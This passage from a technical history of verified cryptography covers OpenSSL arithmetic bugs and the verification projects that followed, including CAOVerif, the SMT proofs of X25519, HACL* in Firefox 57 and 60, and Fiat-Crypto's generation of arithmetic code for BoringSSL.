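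In 2012 Brumley and colleagues used the fault to steal keys. As in the kind of attack described earlier, the attacker chooses a point that makes the connection fail only if the next digit of the secret has a certain value. Finding such a point typically takes around 2^26 or 2^27 random tries on the attacker's own machine. The attack also requires the server to reuse its secret. OpenSSL servers did this by default, generating one key pair when the application started and keeping it to save time.

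Recovering the entire key took 633 connections on average. An attacker with the key could impersonate the server and decrypt recorded sessions that had used it. The fix was four years old by then, but Brumley and colleagues noted that versions of Debian and Ubuntu still contained the faulty code.

They also considered whether a proof would have prevented the fault. They rewrote the reduction in CAO, a small language for cryptography, and tried to verify it with the tool CAOVerif. The proof failed at the claim that S − c·p is always below 2^256, which corresponds to claiming that 21 is below 16 in the small example. They pointed out that the programmers had correctly implemented a wrong design, so comparing the code with the design would not have helped. The version they verified subtracts p in a loop until the result is small enough. It is correct, but the number of iterations depends on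 secret data, so a browser could not safely use it as written.

### Carries, comments and typos

A draft of *Systematic Synthesis of Elliptic Curve Cryptography Implementations*, by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, lists the first 15 errors they could find in the mathematical parts of deployed cryptographic code. Eleven concerned arithmetic on numbers stored in several words. Seven of these were in OpenSSL, and the others were in Go's library, the Nettle library, and two implementations of curve arithmetic. A sample gathered this way cannot show how common such errors are, but it shows that experts make them repeatedly.

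Several of the OpenSSL errors were overflows, in which a sum grows too large for its word and loses its top bits. Programmers prevent them by working out on paper how large each intermediate value can get. In OpenSSL's P-256 code, the programmer had marked results with the comment "doesn't overflow", and some of these comments were wrong. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues reproduce parts of the developers' discussion in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*. The developer who wrote the first fix admitted to having "got math wrong", and someone then found a counterexample to it. The developers settled on a version that was slightly slower on some processors and had passed about six billion random tests. That many tests would very probably expose an error that affects one input in 54 million, but could miss a much rarer one.

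Another overflow in OpenSSL, reported in 2015, was next to a comment that read "can this overflow?". According to Erbsen and colleagues, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Peter Schwabe estimated that a well-equipped attacker could exploit it. In 2016, OpenSSL also had an overflow in its code for Poly1305, which computes the tag that protects a message against tampering. If the sender's code computes a wrong tag, a receiver with correct code will reject a genuine message.

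The fault in curve25519-donna, a C implementation of X25519, was an incomplete reduction modulo the prime 2^255 − 19. The 19 numbers from 2^255 − 19 to 2^255 − 1 fit into 255 bits, but they must be reduced to the equivalent numbers from 0 to 18 by subtracting the prime. A program that omits this final subtraction may output 2^255 − 16 where another outputs 3. The two sides of a connection would then derive different keys from the same point. A random test has practically no chance of hitting one of these 19 values.

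A typo can be equally hard to detect. The fastest software for Ed25519, a signature scheme that uses a close relative of Curve25519, included 16,184 lines of assembly-like code. In one line, the programmer had added a carry to r1 instead of r2. The mistake does no harm when the carry is zero, and random tests would not have caught it.

TweetNaCl's designers wanted the cryptographic library to be short enough for people to check all of it by eye. But Beurdouche and colleagues list TweetNaCl and curve25519-donna among the libraries by skilled authors in which errors came to light in 2014. Brevity also made TweetNaCl slow. Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Verifying Curve25519 Software*, found that X25519 took more than ten times as long in TweetNaCl as in the fastest assembly code.

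Doubts about correctness also kept fast code out of use. The designers of NaCl, the larger library on which TweetNaCl is based, announced in 2011 that they would add the new Ed25519 software. Chen and colleagues noted that NaCl still lacked it three years later because auditing the code took so long. A full audit of OpenSSL would have cost an estimated $250,000 and would have needed repeating as the code changed. In 2015 Emilia Kasper of the OpenSSL team presented the problem to academics as an open challenge at a conference on applied cryptography.

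### A verified protocol on unverified arithmetic

One verified implementation of TLS already existed by then. Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues had published miTLS in 2013, and unlike the TLS models that researchers analysed in ProVerif, it was a program that could connect to real servers. They wrote it in F#, a functional language for Microsoft's .NET platform, and stated its security properties in F7, a system that adds logical conditions to F# types and checks them automatically. They proved that if the underlying primitives meet their cryptographic definitions, an attacker cannot read or alter the data that the program sends.

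To prove this, the team had to reimplement the protocol in a language suited to proofs. For the primitives, miTLS called existing .NET code or the Bouncy Castle library, and neither was verified. The theorem therefore assumed that the primitives had none of the faults described above. A browser maker adopting miTLS would have had to replace its own TLS code and ship the .NET runtime, and would still have depended on unverified arithmetic.

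### Days of computing for one multiplication

Chen and colleagues started with the fastest existing code for X25519, which was written in qhasm, a notation in which each line becomes exactly one processor instruction. The code had two versions for 64-bit processors, one with four limbs of 64 bits and one with five limbs of 51 bits. The proofs cover the "ladder step", the sequence of 18 field operations that X25519 repeats for every bit of the secret. Tsai's *Software Verification with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2017) gives the size of the verified code as about 1,500 lines.

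As in the earlier example of the branch-free swap, an SMT solver, here one named Boolector, searches for values that would refute a claim about the code. Suppose a fragment sets r to 0, adds 19x and then adds 19y, and the programmer claims that r ends up as 19x + 19y. A translator gives each successive value of r its own name and asks for numbers such that

r₀ = 0, r₁ = r₀ + 19x, r₂ = r₁ + 19y, and r₂ ≠ 19x + 19y.

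The solver cannot verify a whole multiplication in one query, so a person has to divide the proof using midconditions, which are statements about the variables at some point in the code. The solver then proves that the code before that point makes the midcondition true, and that the code after it produces the right result whenever the midcondition holds.

In the five-limb version, a number x stands for x₀ + 2^51·x₁ + 2^102·x₂ + 2^153·x₃ + 2^204·x₄. When the program multiplies x by y, the term x₁y₄ has weight 2^51·2^204 = 2^255, which is the same as 19 modulo the prime. The program therefore adds 19·x₁y₄ to the lowest limb of the result, and treats the other high terms in the same way:

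s₀ = x₀y₀ + 19(x₁y₄ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂ + x₄y₁).

A midcondition with only such equations was too weak. The next part of the code moves the excess bits of each s into the following limb, and if s₀ could be any 128-bit number, some of these bits would be lost, so Chen and colleagues had to add bounds. For limbs below 2^51, s₀ is at most 77·2^102, well below the size at which bits would be lost. This is the same kind of claim as a "doesn't overflow" comment, but a solver checks it.

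They did most of the work in Boolector and used Coq for statements about remainders that it could not prove. The two Coq proofs for multiplication had fewer than 800 and 600 lines. On an early version of the four-limb code with a known bug, which seems to have been the misplaced carry in the Ed25519 software, the solver found a counterexample in under nine seconds. Proofs for correct code took much longer:

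| Multiplication modulo | Limbs | Midconditions | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^127 − 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 h 21 min |
| 2^255 − 19, 64-bit limbs | 4 | 19 | 1 h 14 min |
| 2^255 − 19, 51-bit limbs | 5 | 27 | 94 h 18 min |
| 2^255 − 19, another 51-bit version | 5 | 3 | 4 h 47 min |

Erbsen and colleagues later cited the increase from 1 to 27 as evidence that the labour grows steeply with the size of the prime, even though the argument for correctness stays the same. The comparison is rough, because the two programs divide their numbers into limbs differently and Chen and colleagues had not tried to find the smallest number of midconditions. The version in the last row, which computes the product in three separate phases, needed only 3. The number also depends on how much work people leave to the solver. In one part of that version, an additional midcondition cut the solver's time from 45 hours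 to less than four and a half.

The proof does not cover the C code around the ladder step, the translation from qhasm to machine code, or timing leaks. Chen and colleagues wrote that nobody was close to verifying a complete library optimised for speed. A browser would have gained one verified routine for one family of processors, and any later change to the routine could have required new midconditions and more days of computing.

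Bernstein and Schwabe tried to reduce the labour with gfverif, a tool that checks C code using a computer algebra system and needs far fewer annotations. They called it an alpha test and warned users not to rely on it.

### From a security theorem to machine code

In 2015 Andrew Appel of Princeton University published a Coq proof that OpenSSL's C code for SHA-256, a widely used hash function, computes the function defined in the US standard. The proof used a logic for C programs that is itself proved sound in Coq. That logic is connected to CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve the behavior of the programs it compiles. The guarantee therefore extended to the machine code if the user compiled with CompCert.

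Later that year Beringer, Petcher, Ye and Appel did the same for OpenSSL's HMAC, which uses a hash function and a secret key to compute an authentication tag. They also proved that HMAC is a PRF under standard assumptions about the inner workings of SHA-256. Erbsen and colleagues describe the work as combining a security proof with correctness proofs for the C code and the compiler. All of it is in Coq, and the security proof and the code proof use the same specification. In most other projects, a reader has to compare the definition in the security proof with the one the programmers implemented, and differences between them can conceal errors.

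This was the most complete guarantee of the period, but it did not address the bugs that worried maintainers most, which were rare carry errors in arithmetic modulo large primes. SHA-256 doesn't use such arithmetic. A hash function also mixes its input so thoroughly that almost any mistake changes almost every output, so ordinary tests find it. Chen and colleagues made the same point about the cipher AES. The proof did not cover timing, and it extended to machine code only through CompCert, while browser makers used compilers that produced faster code and often hand-written assembly. Erbsen and colleagues wanted to use a verified compiler for their own code but found that existing ones did not make good enough use of the processor.

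### Three curves in F*

Zinzindohoué, Bartzia and Bhargavan (2016), in *A Verified Extensible Library of Elliptic Curves*, took up the challenge that practitioners had set the year before. They criticised Chen and colleagues' approach because the assembly for each curve is completely different, so each new curve needs a new proof. Even the same curve needs a new proof if the division into limbs changes.

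Their library, written in F*, covers Curve25519, P-256 and the larger Curve448. They wrote one general implementation of large-integer arithmetic and verified it once for many ways of dividing a number into limbs. To add a curve, a programmer supplies its parameters, a choice of limbs and a verified routine for reduction modulo its prime. Erbsen and colleagues counted about 600 lines of such additions per curve. Secret numbers have an abstract type that allows addition, multiplication and similar operations but provides no way to inspect a value, so the F* checker enforces secret independence in the source code.

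Zinzindohoué and colleagues reported that the code was about 100 times slower than optimised C. Erbsen and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds for one X25519 computation, about 290 times as long as the 69 microseconds taken by the best assembly. The F* code ran as an OCaml program. OCaml is a high-level language with automatic memory management, and nothing guaranteed that its compiler would preserve the protection against timing leaks.

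The specification had a gap as well. Erbsen and colleagues found that neither this library, nor gfverif, nor the proof by Chen and colleagues guarantees at the top level that the final number is below the prime. The incomplete reduction in curve25519-donna could therefore have satisfied all three specifications. (Erbsen and colleagues were promoting a competing approach, but anyone can check this point by reading the specifications.)

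### Speed, repeated labour and readable code

Beurdouche and colleagues listed the conditions for putting verified code into Firefox, and wrote that a loss of performance was generally not acceptable. Of the curve code in these projects, only the assembly that Chen and colleagues verified was already among the fastest available.

Fast code multiplied the work, because the programs differed by processor and by prime. On a 64-bit processor, the best C code for Curve25519 uses five limbs, and one multiplication takes 25 products of limbs. On a 32-bit processor, it uses ten limbs and 100 products. P-256 has a different prime and needs a different reduction method. Erbsen and colleagues complained that for each of these programs, experts write out the instructions, optimise them, and then annotate the result until a solver accepts it. They built Fiat-Crypto to generate the programs from a general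 algorithm that is proved once.

Maintainers also had to be able to work with the verified code. Mozilla's NSS runs on many platforms, some of which its automatic tests do not cover, and its engineers review every change by reading it. They asked for readable code that would fit this process. Few of them could have reviewed F*, annotated qhasm or a Coq proof, so they needed verified code in ordinary C. HACL*, the successor to the F* curve library, provided it.

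## HACL* and Firefox, 2016–2018

HACL* (High-Assurance Cryptographic Library) came out of Project Everest, a collaboration between Microsoft Research and INRIA, the French research institute for computer science, that began in 2016. *Everest* (2017), by Bhargavan, Bond and colleagues, lists members in Paris, Cambridge and Redmond, one of whom also worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The paper gives the project's goal as building a verified version of TLS and the other components of HTTPS, and replacing the existing software with it.

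Mozilla had a narrower aim, which was to use proofs to raise confidence in NSS one piece at a time. NSS was old and contained a lot of legacy code. As Beurdouche and colleagues recount, its engineers had considered redesigning it completely in the style of BoringSSL, or hiring more people, but saw no clear way to do either. They worked on the proofs with four members of Everest: Benjamin Beurdouche, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Jonathan Protzenko and Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué. Bhargavan and Zinzindohoué had already worked on the slow F* curve library of 2016.

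### From RFC 7748 to C

The work on X25519 starts with RFC 7748, the standard that defines it. A developer transcribes the standard into F*, a functional programming language whose types can include logical conditions. An ordinary type might require a variable to be an integer, while an F* type can require an integer from 0 to 2^255 − 20. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué, in *HACL⋆, une bibliothèque cryptographique formellement vérifiée dans Firefox* (2018), show the specification of the field arithmetic, which includes these two lines:

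```
let prime = pow2 255 - 19
let fmul e1 e2 = (e1 * e2) % prime
```

`pow2 255` is 2^255, and `%` gives the remainder after division. Integers in a specification can be as large as necessary, so the specification has no limbs, carries or overflows. Another function decodes the secret and the point from 32 bytes each, runs the ladder, and encodes the result as 32 bytes.

The specification of X25519 is only 73 lines long. One team member translated each standard, and others checked the translation independently. F* can also turn the specification into a slow OCaml program, which the developers ran on the standard's test vectors.

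The HACL* developers wrote the fast implementation in Low*, a subset of F* that corresponds closely to C. Low* programs can use fixed-size integers and arrays, but not lists or integers of unlimited size. They mostly followed the fastest C code they could find. For X25519, they took ideas from a version of curve25519-donna that stores each number in five limbs of 51 bits.

A short function from the library's Poly1305 code shows how F* connects an implementation with its specification. Poly1305 works modulo 2^130 − 5, and a number fits into three limbs of 42 or 44 bits. To add b to a, the function `fsum` adds the corresponding limbs and ignores carries:

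a₀ ← a₀ + b₀, a₁ ← a₁ + b₁, a₂ ← a₂ + b₂.

Beurdouche (2020), in *Formal Verification for High Assurance Security Software in F*, gives the contract for this function. The precondition is that a and b point to allocated memory, that they do not overlap, and that each of the three sums fits into a 64-bit word. The postcondition is that the function has changed only a, and that

eval(a afterwards) = fadd(eval(a before), eval(b before)).

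Here eval gives the number that the limbs represent, and fadd is addition as the specification defines it. Z3 cannot prove this equation on its own, so the programmer states two lemmas, one about eval and one about how remainders behave under addition. F* proves the lemmas and uses them to complete the proof.

The condition on the sums has the same purpose as the "doesn't overflow" comments in OpenSSL, but F* rejects any code that calls `fsum` without proving that the condition holds. A 44-bit limb leaves 20 bits of its word unused, so a program can add about a million such numbers before it has to carry.

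Such proofs can also show that a precaution in the code is unnecessary. At the end of a multiplication, curve25519-donna moves a carry from the second limb to the third. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué report that their proof works without this step, so the code can omit it.

The developers combine many contracts like that of `fsum` to prove one theorem about the function that other programs call: if the output, secret and point are 32-byte arrays in allocated memory, the output ends up holding exactly the bytes that the specification computes from the secret and the point, and no other array changes.

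This theorem covers functional correctness and part of memory safety. F* checks the rest by requiring proof that every array access stays within bounds. The theorem also closes a gap in the 2016 library's specification. The specification now encodes a number below the prime, so a program with the incomplete reduction once found in curve25519-donna could not satisfy it.

A tool named KreMLin (now KaRaMeL) translates the Low* program into C. It deletes the contracts and lemmas, which have no effect on the computation, and keeps the names and structure of the rest. For X25519, other programs see a C function with three parameters:

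`void Hacl_Curve25519_crypto_scalarmult(uint8_t *output, uint8_t *secret, uint8_t *point);`

The requirement of 32 bytes per array no longer appears in the C code. If a C programmer passes a shorter array, the compiler will not report an error, even though the theorem does not cover that call.

### Secrets that a program cannot compare

HACL* deals with timing leaks by giving keys and intermediate results their own integer type. A program can add, subtract and multiply values of this type and combine their bits, because most processors take the same time for these operations whatever the values are. The type has no division, which is slower for some values than for others. It has no comparison that returns true or false, so a program cannot branch on a secret. A program also cannot use a secret as an array index.

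A program may convert a public integer into a secret one, but not the reverse. Proofs must refer to secret values, so a function is provided to reveal them, but F* allows it only in specifications and in proof code that is erased before compilation.

The 2016 library already used an abstract type for secrets. Protzenko, Zinzindohoué and colleagues (2017) justified this method in *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** with a theorem that every program that passes the type checker has secret independence. The theorem assumes that the basic operations on secrets leak nothing, so the small library that defines them must be written carefully.

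The branch-free swap in X25519 fits these rules. *The HACL\* approach*, a post by a developer who worked on NSS, uses it as an example. The specification is an ordinary "if". The program instead uses a secret mask c, which is all zeros or all ones. It computes t = (x XOR y) AND c, then XORs t into both x and y.

Take the 4-bit numbers x = 1011 and y = 0110, for which x XOR y = 1101.

| | c = 0000 | c = 1111 |
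|---|---|---|
| t | 0000 | 1101 |
| new x | 1011 | 0110 |
| new y | 0110 | 1011 |

The numbers have changed places in the right-hand column, although the program carried out the same instructions in both. The method works only if c has one of these two values. If c were 0100, t would be 0100 and the results would be 1111 and 0010, neither of which is an original number. The type of c therefore allows only all zeros or all ones, and every caller has to prove that it supplies one of them. F* needed a few helper lemmas to prove that this version gives the same results as the "if".

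Programs can compare secrets in a similar way. The function `eq_mask` returns a word whose bits are all 1 if two secrets are equal, and zero if they differ. The result is also secret, so the program can use it as the c in another masking step but not as the condition of an "if".

Protzenko and colleagues use such masks for the final reduction in a version of Poly1305 with five limbs of 26 bits. A number in this form is at least the prime 2^130 − 5 exactly when its upper four limbs have every bit set and its lowest limb is at least 2^26 − 5. The program computes a mask for each of the five conditions, combines the masks with AND, and uses the result to subtract either the prime or zero without branching.

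The type permits multiplication, but on some processors, such as the ARM Cortex-M3, multiplication time depends on the numbers being multiplied. Beurdouche warns that projects using the C code have to watch for such platforms. The rule about array positions excludes a common way of writing AES, in which the program reads tables at secret positions. The 2017 version of HACL* did not include AES.

### What users have to trust

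Besides the specification, F* and Z3, users of HACL* have to trust KreMLin, because an error in its translation to C could introduce a bug into a correct Low* program. Protzenko and colleagues proved on paper that a simplified model of the translation preserves the program's results and its sequence of branches and memory accesses. Their proof ends at Clight, the subset of C that the verified compiler CompCert starts from, and one transcription step near the beginning had no specific proof. KreMLin was about 10,000 lines of unverified OCaml. *The HACL\* approach* said it was probably the weakest link because it was a young program that "probably contains bugs".

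A C compiler then translates KreMLin's output into machine code. CompCert would have preserved functional correctness and memory safety in this step, but the resulting programs were too slow. In tests by Protzenko and colleagues, ChaCha20 and Salsa20 ran about three times slower than with GCC, a mainstream compiler, and Poly1305 and Curve25519 ran 30 to 60 times slower. Beurdouche reports a smaller slowdown for Curve25519, about sixfold. CompCert lacked the 128-bit integers needed for the product of two limbs, so HACL* had to emulate them with pairs of 64-bit integers.

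The developers therefore used GCC and Clang and tested the compiled code, partly with a tool that looks for timing leaks. Protzenko and colleagues also switched off GCC's automatic vectorisation for some benchmarks. Vectorisation makes ciphers faster, but it restructures the code so much that they preferred not to trust it.

### Effort and speed

The 2017 library covered the ciphers ChaCha20 and Salsa20, the hash functions SHA-256 and SHA-512, HMAC and Poly1305 for authentication tags, X25519 for key exchange, and Ed25519 for signatures. It also offered combinations of these, such as ChaCha20 with Poly1305 for encryption. The table shows Beurdouche's line counts for some of its parts.

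| Part | Specification | Low* code and proofs | Generated C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 | 70 | 691 | 243 |
| SHA-256 | 96 | 622 | 313 |
| Shared large-integer library | – | 1,508 | – |
| Poly1305 | 45 | 3,208 | 451 |
| X25519 field library | – | 3,849 | – |
| X25519 | 73 | 1,901 | 798 |
| Ed25519 | 148 | 7,219 | 2,479 |
| Entire library | 801 | 22,926 | 7,225 |

(The last total is doubtful, because the entries for generated C in Beurdouche's full table add up to only 5,898.)

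Ciphers and hash functions were fairly easy to verify, since their specifications and implementations perform much the same steps, and each took around one person-week. The three primitives that use large integers, Poly1305, X25519 and Ed25519, took several person-months. Their Low* source can be six times as long as the C code, and most of the difference is proof. Combining primitives took a few person-days.

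The team saved work by verifying much of the large-integer code once and using it for all three primitives. KreMLin then generated a separate, specialised copy for each one, so sharing the code did not slow the programs down.

A computer needs about two and a half hours to check the whole library. About 21 minutes of that is for X25519, including both libraries listed in the table. Chen and colleagues' solver took longer than that to verify a single multiplication. The comparison is rough, because they verified existing assembly, while the HACL* team could write code to suit the proofs and added thousands of lines to help the solver.

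Beurdouche also compares the speed of HACL* on a 64-bit Intel processor with that of three other libraries, including libsodium, a popular library with the same interface as NaCl. The figures for ChaCha20, Poly1305 and SHA-256 are processor cycles per byte of a 16-kilobyte message, and those for X25519 are cycles per operation, so lower is better.

| Primitive | HACL* | OpenSSL (C) | libsodium (C) | TweetNaCl | OpenSSL (assembly) |
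|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 | 6.37 | 7.84 | 6.96 | – | 1.24 |
| Poly1305 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 2.48 | 32.65 | 0.67 |
| SHA-256 | 13.43 | 16.11 | 12.00 | – | 7.77 |
| X25519 | 154,580 | 358,764 | 162,184 | 2,108,716 | – |

HACL* was about as fast as the best C code, and for X25519 it was slightly faster than libsodium. OpenSSL's C code did badly on X25519 because it was designed for 32-bit arithmetic. In a public benchmark, the fastest X25519 assembly, which Chen and colleagues had verified, was only 1.08 times as fast as HACL*, according to Protzenko and colleagues.

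For ciphers and authentication tags, assembly remained much faster than HACL*. Even with the processor's vector instructions, HACL*'s ChaCha20 needed 2.87 cycles per byte, more than twice as many as OpenSSL's assembly. HACL* took over two and a half times as long as libsodium for Ed25519 signatures because it did not precompute multiples of the fixed base point.

HACL* performed much worse on 32-bit processors. On a small ARM computer running a 32-bit system, X25519 took 5.2 million cycles in HACL* and 1.8 million in OpenSSL. The 128-bit products were again the cause. The team could have written and verified separate 32-bit code, but each version required more proof work. An experiment with this approach for Poly1305 came close to libsodium's speed.

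### Getting generated code into NSS

Mozilla could also have kept its existing C code and tried to verify it with other tools. *The HACL\* approach* gives reasons for generating new code, including that the F* specifications can serve as building blocks for proofs about larger algorithms and protocols. But Mozilla then had to trust the large body of third-party software that produces the code.

*Shipping (some) HACL* (2018), the second post in the same series, lists Mozilla's criteria for new code. The code had to be correct, fast and readable, and it had to run on every platform NSS supported or leave older code in place where it could not. NSS developers also had to be able to bring in improvements from HACL*, send fixes back, and run the verification tools on their own systems.

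The 64-bit version of X25519 was the first HACL* code in Firefox. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué believed it was the fastest portable C implementation. A few microseconds matter little in Firefox, which runs X25519 only as a client, but they matter more to some organisations that use NSS on servers, which handle many connections.

Code review was harder because the first C files from KreMLin "weren't that great", according to *Shipping (some) HACL*. They contained empty branches, code that could never run, superfluous variables and unhelpful names. If Mozilla's engineers had cleaned up the files by hand, the proofs would no longer have applied to the code, so the researchers improved KreMLin and regenerated the files.

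The generated code still had minor flaws, and reviewers accepted code that they would have rejected if a person had written it. For example, KreMLin could not produce `const`, C's marker for inputs that a function must not overwrite, so Firefox's X25519 wrapper has to drop it.

Mozilla reviewed both the specification and the generated C, even though the proof is supposed to make reviewing the C unnecessary. Users would run the C, and Mozilla did not want to depend entirely on a new toolchain. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué hoped that engineers would eventually trust the tools enough to review only the specification.

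The engineers also needed to know that the files in NSS were still the ones the tools had produced. NSS's continuous-integration system builds and tests the library whenever a developer submits a change. Mozilla added a job that rechecks the HACL* proofs on every submission, generates the C files, applies NSS's formatting rules and compares the result with the files in NSS. If someone has altered a verified file, the comparison fails. To adopt a newer version of HACL*, an engineer replaces the files and updates the job to match.

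This job cannot show that the code works on every computer. The HACL* team had tried the code on relatively few kinds of machine, and NSS also had to run on old ones. The new code caused problems on BSD and Solaris, which the two teams fixed quickly. The header file that gives HACL* access to vector instructions took several attempts before it worked everywhere. The F* proofs rely on this header but do not cover it, because it is hand-written C. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué write that the integration took several months.

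### Firefox 57 and Firefox 60

Mozilla announced the first result on 13 September 2017, after the new X25519 code had reached Nightly, the test version of Firefox. It believed Firefox was the first major browser with formally verified cryptographic primitives. On 64-bit platforms, the new code computed 19,500 scalar multiplications per second, compared with 15,100 for the old code. That is about 29% more operations per second, or 23% less time for each one, though Mozilla described it as almost 20% faster.

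Firefox 57 brought the code to ordinary users in November 2017. ChaCha20 and Poly1305 were in Nightly by January 2018 and reached the regular release in May with Firefox 60. "Shipping (some) HACL*" lists what NSS contained by then: X25519 for 64-bit processors, Poly1305 for both 32-bit and 64-bit, and ChaCha20 with and without vector instructions. X25519 on 32-bit processors still used older, unverified code.

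Most of NSS had not changed. HACL* offered a verified combination of ChaCha20 and Poly1305, but NSS used only the two primitives and combined them in its own C code. In January 2018, Beurdouche and colleagues still listed P-256, RSA signatures, SHA-2, HMAC, the code that parses incoming data and the TLS protocol itself as future work. Mozilla added more verified code in the following years.

AES-GCM was the most important omission for everyday browsing. According to Mozilla usage data that Beurdouche cited in 2020, it protected 91% of secure web traffic, leaving at most 9% for ChaCha20-Poly1305. So after a typical key exchange with the verified X25519 code, Firefox encrypted the page with unverified code.

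## Fiat-Crypto and Chrome, 2015–2019

Firefox still ran unverified X25519 code on 32-bit processors after it adopted HACL*, because the HACL* developers would have had to write and verify a second version by hand. Andres Erbsen, Jade Philipoom, Jason Gross, Robert Sloan and Adam Chlipala at MIT wanted to end such repetition. Their program, Fiat-Crypto, contains general algorithms for arithmetic modulo a prime, with Coq proofs that hold for any prime and any division into limbs. Given a prime and a word size, it produces C code and a proof that the code is correct. BoringSSL's developers began to replace their own code with this output in 2017.

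### Numbers as lists of pairs

People who write fast arithmetic by hand choose the limbs first, and the rest of the program and any proof about it depend on that choice. The ten limbs that suit Curve25519 on a 32-bit processor alternate between 26 and 25 bits because 255 divided by 10 is 25.5.

The algorithms in Fiat-Crypto use a looser notation, in which a number is a list of pairs. Each pair consists of a weight and a value, and the list stands for the sum of all weights times their values. Erbsen and colleagues give three ways to write 95:

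(16, 5), (1, 15)

(1, 5), (10, 9)

(1, 1), (1, 6), (44, 2)

The order doesn't matter, and a weight may occur more than once. The weights are known when Fiat-Crypto generates the code, but the values are known only when the code runs.

To add two numbers, the algorithm joins their lists. To multiply them, it combines every pair (a, x) from the first list with every pair (b, y) from the second to get (ab, xy). In a talk, Erbsen and colleagues multiplied 321 by 76 in this way. The lists (100, 3), (10, 2), (1, 1) and (10, 7), (1, 6) give

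(1000, 21), (100, 18), (100, 14), (10, 12), (10, 7), (1, 6),

which add up to 24,396. The proof that this works for all lists goes by induction on the length of the first list, and takes only a few lines in Coq. It is so short because the values are integers of unlimited size, so overflow cannot occur at this stage.

A real program needs a fixed number of limbs with fixed weights. A second function therefore assigns each pair to the limb with the largest weight that divides the pair's weight, and multiplies the pair's value by the quotient. If the limbs have weights 1, 10 and 100, the pair (500, x) adds 5x to the limb of weight 100.

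### Reduction without division

The product of two 255-bit numbers has up to 510 bits, and the program has to bring it back to about 255. Suppose the prime is s − c, where s is a power of 2. Fiat-Crypto relies on the rule

(a + s·b) mod (s − c) = (a + c·b) mod (s − c).

It holds because a + s·b equals a + c·b plus b times the prime, and adding a multiple of the prime doesn't change the remainder.

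In the earlier example where OpenSSL's method went wrong, 47 modulo 13, s is 16 and c is 3. The rule turns 47 = 15 + 16·2 into 15 + 3·2 = 21, and then 21 = 5 + 16·1 into 5 + 3·1 = 8, the correct answer. The program may stop before it reaches the smallest possible number, as long as the result fits into the limbs. It subtracts the prime a final time only when it converts the number into bytes.

In a list of pairs, the algorithm finds every pair whose weight is a multiple of s, divides that weight by s, and multiplies the pair by c. It divides only weights, so all the divisions happen while Fiat-Crypto generates the code. The algorithm works best if one limb ends exactly where s begins, so programmers accept limbs of 51 bits, or of 26 and 25 bits, and leave part of each word unused.

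### Multiplication modulo 2^127 − 1

The prime 2^127 − 1 is small enough to work through in full. On a 64-bit processor, Fiat-Crypto can use three limbs with weights 1, 2^43 and 2^85:

s = s₀ + 2^43·s₁ + 2^85·s₂

t = t₀ + 2^43·t₁ + 2^85·t₂

Multiplying the two lists gives nine products.

| Weight | Products |
|---|---|
| 1 | s₀t₀ |
| 2^43 | s₀t₁, s₁t₀ |
| 2^85 | s₀t₂, s₂t₀ |
| 2^86 | s₁t₁ |
| 2^128 | s₁t₂, s₂t₁ |
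| 2^170 | s₂t₂ |

No limb has weight 2^86, so s₁t₁ goes into the limb for 2^85 with a factor of 2. The last three products have weights that are multiples of 2^127. For this prime c is 1, so the reduction rule simply divides their weights by 2^127. The weight 2^128 becomes 2, and 2^170 becomes 2^43. The three limbs of the result are therefore

r₀ = s₀t₀ + 2s₁t₂ + 2s₂t₁

r₁ = s₀t₁ + s₁t₀ + s₂t₂

r₂ = s₀t₂ + 2s₁t₁ + s₂t₀.

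An expert would write the same formula by hand. For 2^255 − 19 with ten limbs, the algorithm produces ten such lines of ten products each, with factors of 2, 19 and 38 in the right places. The factors of 2 come from the uneven limbs, and 19 is the value of c.

### From a general algorithm to straight-line code

A program that handled lists and weights while it ran would be far too slow. Fiat-Crypto removes them by partial evaluation, which means carrying out in advance every step that depends only on known inputs. For example, the general function for addition goes through two lists of limbs and adds them one by one. If both lists have three limbs, the loop must run three times whatever the limbs contain, so partial evaluation reduces it to

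n₀ = a₀ + b₀, n₁ = a₁ + b₁, n₂ = a₂ + b₂.

In the 2019 version, Coq did this with its built-in machinery for simplifying expressions. Coq's logic treats an expression and its simplified form as equal, so the proof of the general algorithm carries over to the result. At first, the result mixed the arithmetic with the construction of lists, so the developers had to rewrite their algorithms in continuation-passing style, in which every function takes the next function to run as an argument. Erbsen and colleagues called this requirement "arbitrary and unfortunate". By the time they published an abridged paper in 2020, they had replaced Coq's machinery with their own compiler step, which they had also proved correct.

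### Choosing word sizes

The formulas are now proved for integers of any size, but a processor has words of 32 or 64 bits. Fiat-Crypto handles this difference with interval analysis. The user states a range for each input, and the analysis computes a range for every intermediate value and assigns that value the smallest integer type that can hold the range.

In the example with 2^127 − 1, suppose that s₀ and t₀ are below 2^44 and the other input limbs are below 2^43, which allows one spare bit for each. Then s₀t₀ is below 2^88, and 2s₁t₂ and 2s₂t₁ are each below 2^87, so

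r₀ < 2^88 + 2^87 + 2^87 = 2^89.

The other two limbs of the result are also below 2^89. They don't fit into 64 bits, so the analysis gives them a 128-bit type. The program then carries the excess from limb to limb:

- r₀ keeps its lowest 43 bits and passes a number below 2^46 to r₁.
- r₁ keeps 42 bits and passes a number below 2^47 to r₂.
- r₂ keeps 42 bits and has a number below 2^47 left over. Its weight is 2^127, which is the same as 1 modulo the prime, so it goes back to r₀.
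- r₀ is now below 2^48. It passes a number below 32 to r₁.

At the end, r₀ is below 2^43, r₁ is below 2^42 + 32 and r₂ is below 2^42. All three are within the ranges assumed for the inputs, so the program can use the result in another multiplication straight away.

In Fiat-Crypto, a function inside Coq carries out this calculation, and the developers have proved once that its ranges are always right.

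Intervals are sometimes too crude. Karatsuba's trick for fast multiplication computes (a + b)(c + d) − ac. If all four numbers lie between 0 and 10, the first product is at most 400 and the second at most 100, so the analysis allows for a negative result. But the expression equals ad + bc + bd, which lies between 0 and 300. The programmer can therefore supply this second form for the analysis alone. Coq checks by algebra that the two forms are equal, and the generated code uses the first, which is faster.

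The remaining code is a list of additions, multiplications, shifts and similar operations, without loops, branches or memory addresses that depend on the data. It is therefore secret-independent in the usual model, provided the processor's multiplication takes the same time for all inputs. A short program prints the list as C.

### Montgomery reduction for P-256

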